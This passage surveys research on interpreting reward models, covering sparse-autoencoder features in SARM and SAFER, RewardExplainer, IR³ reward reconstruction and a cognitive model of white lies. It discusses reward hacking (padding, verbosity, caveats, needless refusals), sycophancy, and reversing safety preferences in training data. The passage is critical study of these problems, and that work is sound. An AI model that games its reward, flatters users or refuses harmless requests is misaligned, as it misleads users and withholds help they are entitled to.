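Real training only approximates this, because it can reinforce only the answers that it samples. If the reward model gives a large bonus for footnotes but the baseline almost never writes one, training may never reinforce them. An analyst could then find the bonus by inspecting the reward model, but not by studying the chatbot's answers. Neither method would show what happens inside the chatbot. It might pad its answers because it represents something like "readers want thoroughness", or just because it has a habit of adding a closing paragraph.

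### Breaking activations into features

At each layer, a language model represents text as lists of numbers called activations (4,096 per word or word fragment in Llama-3-8B). A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because the model spreads each idea over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for more meaningful units. It turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths z, keeps only the k largest, and tries to rebuild x from those:

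z = the k largest entries of W·(x − b), with zeros elsewhere

rebuilt x = D·z + b

Training adjusts W, D and b to make the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals. Each column of D gives the direction of one feature. For example, if b is zero and a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), that feature alone, at a strength of 5, exactly reproduces the activations (3, 4). Since only a few features can be active at once, researchers hope that each will stand for one recognisable idea.

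An analyst who fits a linear cost function names her features beforehand, but a sparse autoencoder produces features without names. Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it and asking another language model what the texts have in common.

### A reward model with readable weights

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built such features into a reward model called SARM. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model as it processed ordinary web text. They then removed all the later layers and made the score a weighted sum of the features:

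score = w₁·z₁ + w₂·z₂ + … + w_M·z_M

This model was trained on 80,000 comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula. The largest version has 65,536 features, at most 192 of which can be active for a given answer.

The score is linear again, so each active feature contributes exactly its weight times its strength. But the strengths come from half a language model, and Zhang and colleagues kept training that half on the comparisons while holding the autoencoder fixed. A feature could therefore come to respond to different texts than it did when the autoencoder learned it. They labelled the features after this training, so the labels at least describe the finished model.

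Making the reward model more readable didn't obviously reduce its accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference judgements, the largest SARM model scored 73.6, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model with nearly twice as many parameters. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered SARM's score to 68.4. The features therefore carry useful information, though people may not be able to understand them. In a smaller version, cutting the number of active features from 144 to 48 lowered the score only from 62.5 to 62.0, so shorter explanations may be possible.

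The labels are the weakest part. GPT-4o wrote them, and Zhang and colleagues do not report that anyone checked them. One feature labelled "ethical considerations" has a weight of +0.0007, but the texts that activate it include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The model may be rewarding a polite ending. Another feature, labelled "derogatory and offensive", has a negative weight and activates on a mild joke about Germans and sausages. One sentence about reusable code is among the examples for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice".

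Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of editing a weight. They picked the feature most associated with safe answers in one dataset, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the answers in RewardBench 2. The preferred answers to safety questions scored higher, while the scores of all other answers hardly changed. They show this only in a plot, without numbers.

Part of this result follows from arithmetic. If a feature has a weight of 0.0007 and a strength of 200, multiplying the weight by five must raise the score by 0.56. Beyond that, the test shows that the feature was active mainly on the intended answers, even in new data. But a feature that responded to the words "I can't help with that" would also be active mainly on those answers, so the test doesn't show whether the model rewards safety or the usual phrasing of a refusal.

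### Changing the data through the features

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, applied a sparse autoencoder to finished reward models, without making it part of the score. They trained two small reward models on about 102,000 comparisons of safe and unsafe answers, and then looked for features that distinguished the preferred answers from the rejected ones. For each feature they computed

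contrast = (total strength in preferred − total strength in rejected) / (sum of both totals + a constant)

Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the features with the largest contrasts for relevance to safety on a scale of 1 to 5, and kept 32 that scored 5. In their check on 500 randomly chosen features, GPT-4o's ratings matched people's exactly for over 80% and never differed by more than two points.

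They used the 32 features to give every comparison a safety score. The score is high when the preferred answer has much more of the "safe" features and less of the "unsafe" ones than the rejected answer. To test whether the features identify the data that matters, they reversed the preferences in the highest-scoring comparisons and trained new reward models. The table shows scores on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench after they reversed 5% of the comparisons.

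| Comparisons reversed | Safety, 1B model | Chat, 1B model | Safety, 3B model | Chat, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Chosen by difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Chosen by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

The features identified comparisons that affected safety but not chat. Reversing just 0.5% of the comparisons, about 500, lowered the smaller model's safety score to 83.1. Asking GPT-4o-mini to rate the comparisons directly worked much worse. Reversing the 5% it picked left the safety score at 91.9 and lowered the chat score to 76.8. So the features contain information that another language model couldn't easily get from the text.

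Cleaning the data had a smaller effect. Removing the 4% of comparisons with the lowest safety scores raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 and the larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing random comparisons gave the smaller model scores between 91.2 and 93.0, so some of the improvement could be due to chance.

Some of the low-scoring comparisons also look correct. In one, a user asks how to make an animated GIF from a copyrighted cartoon for personal use. The preferred answer explains how, and the rejected answer refuses. SAFER scores this comparison at −3.94, which counts towards removing it, although training on it would teach a reward model not to favour needless refusals.

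One published feature shows why. Shi and colleagues list it under unsafe behaviour because it was more active in rejected answers, and they call it "harmful or unsafe content". But GPT-4o and the human annotators both describe it as responding to text about avoiding harm. The example given is a refusal to explain a move in the video game *Dark Souls* on the grounds that backstabbing isn't a positive activity. The feature may detect moralising, which annotators dislike for reasons mostly unrelated to danger.

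Shi and colleagues also made a feature linked to refusing harmful requests five times as strong. The scores of preferred answers rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety comparisons and 0.02 in 20 chat comparisons. This is better causal evidence than editing a weight in SARM, because the changed activations still had to pass through the model's later layers and might not have affected the score. But the test was very small, and Shi and colleagues call it preliminary.

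### Testing an explanation by rewriting

An analyst can also ask a language model to explain a reward model's scores in words, without examining the reward model's activations. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to write such explanations. The explainer receives a prompt and two answers, along with which answer the reward model scored higher, and proposes behaviours that might account for the difference, such as "uses more assertive wording".

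Another language model then tests each proposal by rewriting both answers. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower the score. Requiring both score changes helps to exclude effects of the rewriting itself. If the model improves every answer it rewrites, the score will rise even when it removes the behaviour, and the explanation will fail.

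The explainer first learns to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. He and colleagues then generate several explanations for each pair of answers, test them, and train the explainer to prefer those that passed in both directions over those that didn't. The table shows results for the smallest explainer, with 4 billion parameters, on pairs of answers it had not seen. For comparison, it also includes an older method that varies attributes from a fixed list.

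| Reward model | Fixed attributes, passed both ways | GPT-4o, passed both ways | Explainer before testing feedback | Explainer after testing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral | 19.2% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

Training on the test results helped with every reward model, but more than half of the explanations still failed at least one of the two tests. If each rewrite moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of the explanations would pass both. He and colleagues also measured how often an explanation was enough to predict which answer the reward model had preferred. For FsfairX, it was enough 91.6% of the time after training, almost twice the share of explanations that passed both tests. An explanation can describe a real difference between two answers, and even be enough to predict which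 one the reward model preferred, without naming what the reward model responded to.

Passing both tests doesn't prove an explanation correct either. Suppose the explanation is "breaks the solution into steps", but the reward model actually scores longer answers higher. Adding steps makes one answer longer and removing them makes the other shorter, so both scores move as predicted. The rewriting model is told to change as little else as possible, but it can't add steps without adding words. Training on the test results may also favour behaviours that are easy to edit. Changing "can" to "should" makes an answer more assertive, but it's hard to correct a wrong proof without changing anything else.

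He and colleagues then used the explanations to repair the reward models. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral, they identified six behaviours that seemed to earn reward without improving the answer, including padding, repeating the user's own details and quoting precise confidence levels. GPT-5.5 helped decide which behaviours counted as biases. GPT-4o then inserted these behaviours into rejected answers, and the researchers trained the reward models to keep rejecting those answers.

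On a reward-hacking benchmark, which uses answers designed to score highly without being good, RM-Mistral improved from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same number of ordinary comparisons instead raised it to 76.2, so about 70% of the improvement didn't depend on the explanations. For the other two reward models, that share was about 60%. Accuracy on a general benchmark fell slightly for two of the three models and rose for the third.

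### Reconstructing a reward from answers

Outsiders often have no access to a company's reward model. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct one by applying inverse reinforcement learning to the answers of a trained language model and its baseline. Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) and Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) had already connected language models with inverse reinforcement learning. Beigi and colleagues say that such work has mainly served to guide training, whereas they use the method to audit the trained model.

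For each prompt, the method takes one answer from the trained model and four from the baseline. A separate network with 98 million parameters gives each answer a score R, and learns to pick out the trained model's answer:

probability that answer i came from the trained model = exp(Rᵢ) / sum over all five answers j of exp(Rⱼ)

To see why this recovers a reward, take one brief answer and one padded answer, one from each model. The baseline writes either with probability 50%, and the trained model pads with probability 73%. The odds that the padded answer came from the trained model are 0.73 × 0.5 to 0.27 × 0.5, or 2.7 to 1. The network matches these odds if it scores the padded answer 1 higher, and 1 is the true difference in reward (0.1) divided by β (0.1). In general, the best possible score is

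R = log(probability after training / probability before training) + a constant for each prompt

Beigi and colleagues prove that the constant is the only part the answers don't determine. The ambiguity is much smaller than for a driver because the method treats a whole answer as a single action, with no later states whose potentials could shape the reward. But the formula shows that R restates the change in behaviour, much as the reward log π(a | s) restates a policy. R equals the original reward divided by β only if training reached the best possible policy. If training stopped early or missed the footnotes, R describes what training did, and the original reward remains unknown.

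In the main test, Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on five known reward models and reconstructed each one from answers to 50,000 prompts. The rank correlation between the true and reconstructed scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as at least 0.89 in every case. The true and reconstructed rewards ranked pairs of answers the same way in 84% to 88% of cases.

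The reconstructed rewards were also used to train new models. On average over the five cases, the baseline's answers earned a true reward of 2.15, the original trained model's 4.55 and the new model's 4.41, so retraining recovered about 94% of the improvement. GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to the original's in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. This is strong evidence that the reconstruction captures the behaviour. But the new models started from the same baseline and used the same training settings, so the test doesn't show whether the reconstructed reward would work with others. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the same answers without building a separate reward model, did slightly better, with a true reward of 4.52.

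### Looking for reward hacking in the reconstruction

The reconstructed reward is still a neural network, so Beigi and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to its last hidden layer. The final score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so it is easy to rewrite as a sum over the autoencoder's features. For example, if the weights are 2 and 1, the activations (3, 4) give a score of 2·3 + 1·4 = 10. A feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) has the coefficient 2·0.6 + 1·0.8 = 2, and its strength here is 5, which gives the same score of 2·5 = 10. In practice the features only approximate the activations, so the training also penalises errors in the score.

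To find suspicious features, the researchers need between 100 and 500 answers that people already know to be examples of reward hacking. For each feature they compute

hacking index = (average contribution in hacked answers − usual contribution) / usual standard deviation

and flag the features that raise the score of hacked answers and have an index above 2. Suppose a feature for caveats usually contributes 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but 0.6 in hacked answers. Its index is 2.5, so the method flags it. A feature for helpfulness that usually contributes 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 2.2 in hacked answers has an index of only 0.4.

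In a chatbot that wrote overlong answers, the method flagged 22 features, which the researchers grouped into verbosity, restatement, caveats and padding. In a chatbot that refused too often, it flagged 19 features for refusal templates, hedging and safety phrases. GPT-4o labelled the features using only passages from the hacked answers, so a label such as "caveats" would not show whether the feature also responded to useful warnings in good answers. Since the method starts from known examples, it can explain a kind of hacking that people have noticed but may miss one that they haven't, a limitation that Beigi and colleagues acknowledge.

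The total contribution of the flagged features ranked a randomly chosen hacked answer above a randomly chosen normal one in 86% to 91% of cases, depending on the kind of hacking. A simple measure such as length did so in 79% of cases for overlong answers and 63% or less for the other kinds. According to the abstract, the method identifies hacking features with more than 90% precision, but the published results don't include this figure. The nearest measure, average precision in detecting hacked answers, is between 0.78 and 0.84.

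Beigi and colleagues then retrained the chatbots with a penalty on the flagged features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. In an artificial task with a known true reward, that reward rose from 3.52 to 4.38, compared with 3.95 for the best existing method. These results support the claim that the flagged features, taken together, are related to hacking, but they don't confirm the individual labels, because the penalty applied to all of the features at once. A comparison with penalties on an equal number of randomly chosen features would have strengthened the evidence.

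Beigi and colleagues describe their results as showing what objective a trained model has internalised, but this claim goes further than their evidence. The features belong to the small network that learned to tell two models' answers apart, and the chatbot may contain nothing that corresponds to them. To find out, a researcher would have to look for similar features in the chatbot's activations, change them while it writes, and see whether it stops padding its answers. SARM and SAFER do examine the inside of a language model, but it is the reward model, not the chatbot.

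### Politeness as a weighted sum

A much simpler reconstruction starts from terms that people chose. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a model that psychologists had developed to explain white lies. Someone has baked a cake and asks how it was. The speaker privately gives it between one and five stars and chooses among eight replies, such as "terrible" and "not amazing". The model assumes that the speaker follows the softmax rule, with the reward

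ω₁ · (how well the reply conveys the true rating) + ω₂ · (how good it makes the listener feel) + ω₃ · (how well it projects a chosen image)

The last term covers wanting to seem honest or kind. Another parameter, φ, describes the desired impression, from 0 (entirely kind) to 1 (entirely informative).

Suppose the cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" infers one star with probability 0.8 and expects 1.2 stars on average. For "not amazing", the probability is 0.3 and the average is 2.3. The first term is the logarithm of the probability, and the second is the average. If we leave out the last term, a speaker who weights the first two at 0.7 and 0.3 gets 0.20 from "terrible" and −0.15 from "not amazing", so she tends to be blunt. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, she gets 0.63 from "terrible" and 0.90 from "not amazing", so she softens her reply.

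Murthy and colleagues fitted these parameters to the replies of commercial models released in 2024 and 2025. People named the terms, so no language model had to label anything. But nobody knows a chatbot's true weights, so the fit can only be checked indirectly. On replies left out of the fitting, the fitted parameters had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameters, which are a weak baseline.

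A better check was to change the instructions. When the prompt told a model to be informative, the fitted weight on conveying the truth rose, as expected. When the prompt told it to make the listener feel good, the main changes were a rise in the weight on projecting an image and a sharp fall in φ, rather than a change in the weight on the listener's feelings. Murthy and colleagues interpret this apparent preference for seeming kind over being kind as a sign of sycophancy. The pattern might also result from how the fit divides similar motives between two terms, since being kind and seeming kind usually lead to the same reply.

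Models that reasoned before answering put more weight on seeming informative than those that didn't, with φ about 0.2 higher. But OpenAI's and Google's reasoning and non-reasoning versions were different models, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference.

The researchers could control the training of open models, so they compared two base models, two sets of human or synthetic feedback and two training algorithms. Most of the change in the politeness weights happened in the first quarter of training. Qwen gave more weight to conveying the truth than Llama did with every combination of feedback and algorithm. The runs that used a reward model used the same one for both, so nobody could have predicted the difference from the reward model alone. The difference came from the base models, whose probabilities are multiplied by exp(reward/β) in the formula for the trained model. IR³ divides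 those probabilities out and describes only what training changed, while the politeness weights describe the finished model, including tendencies it had before this training.
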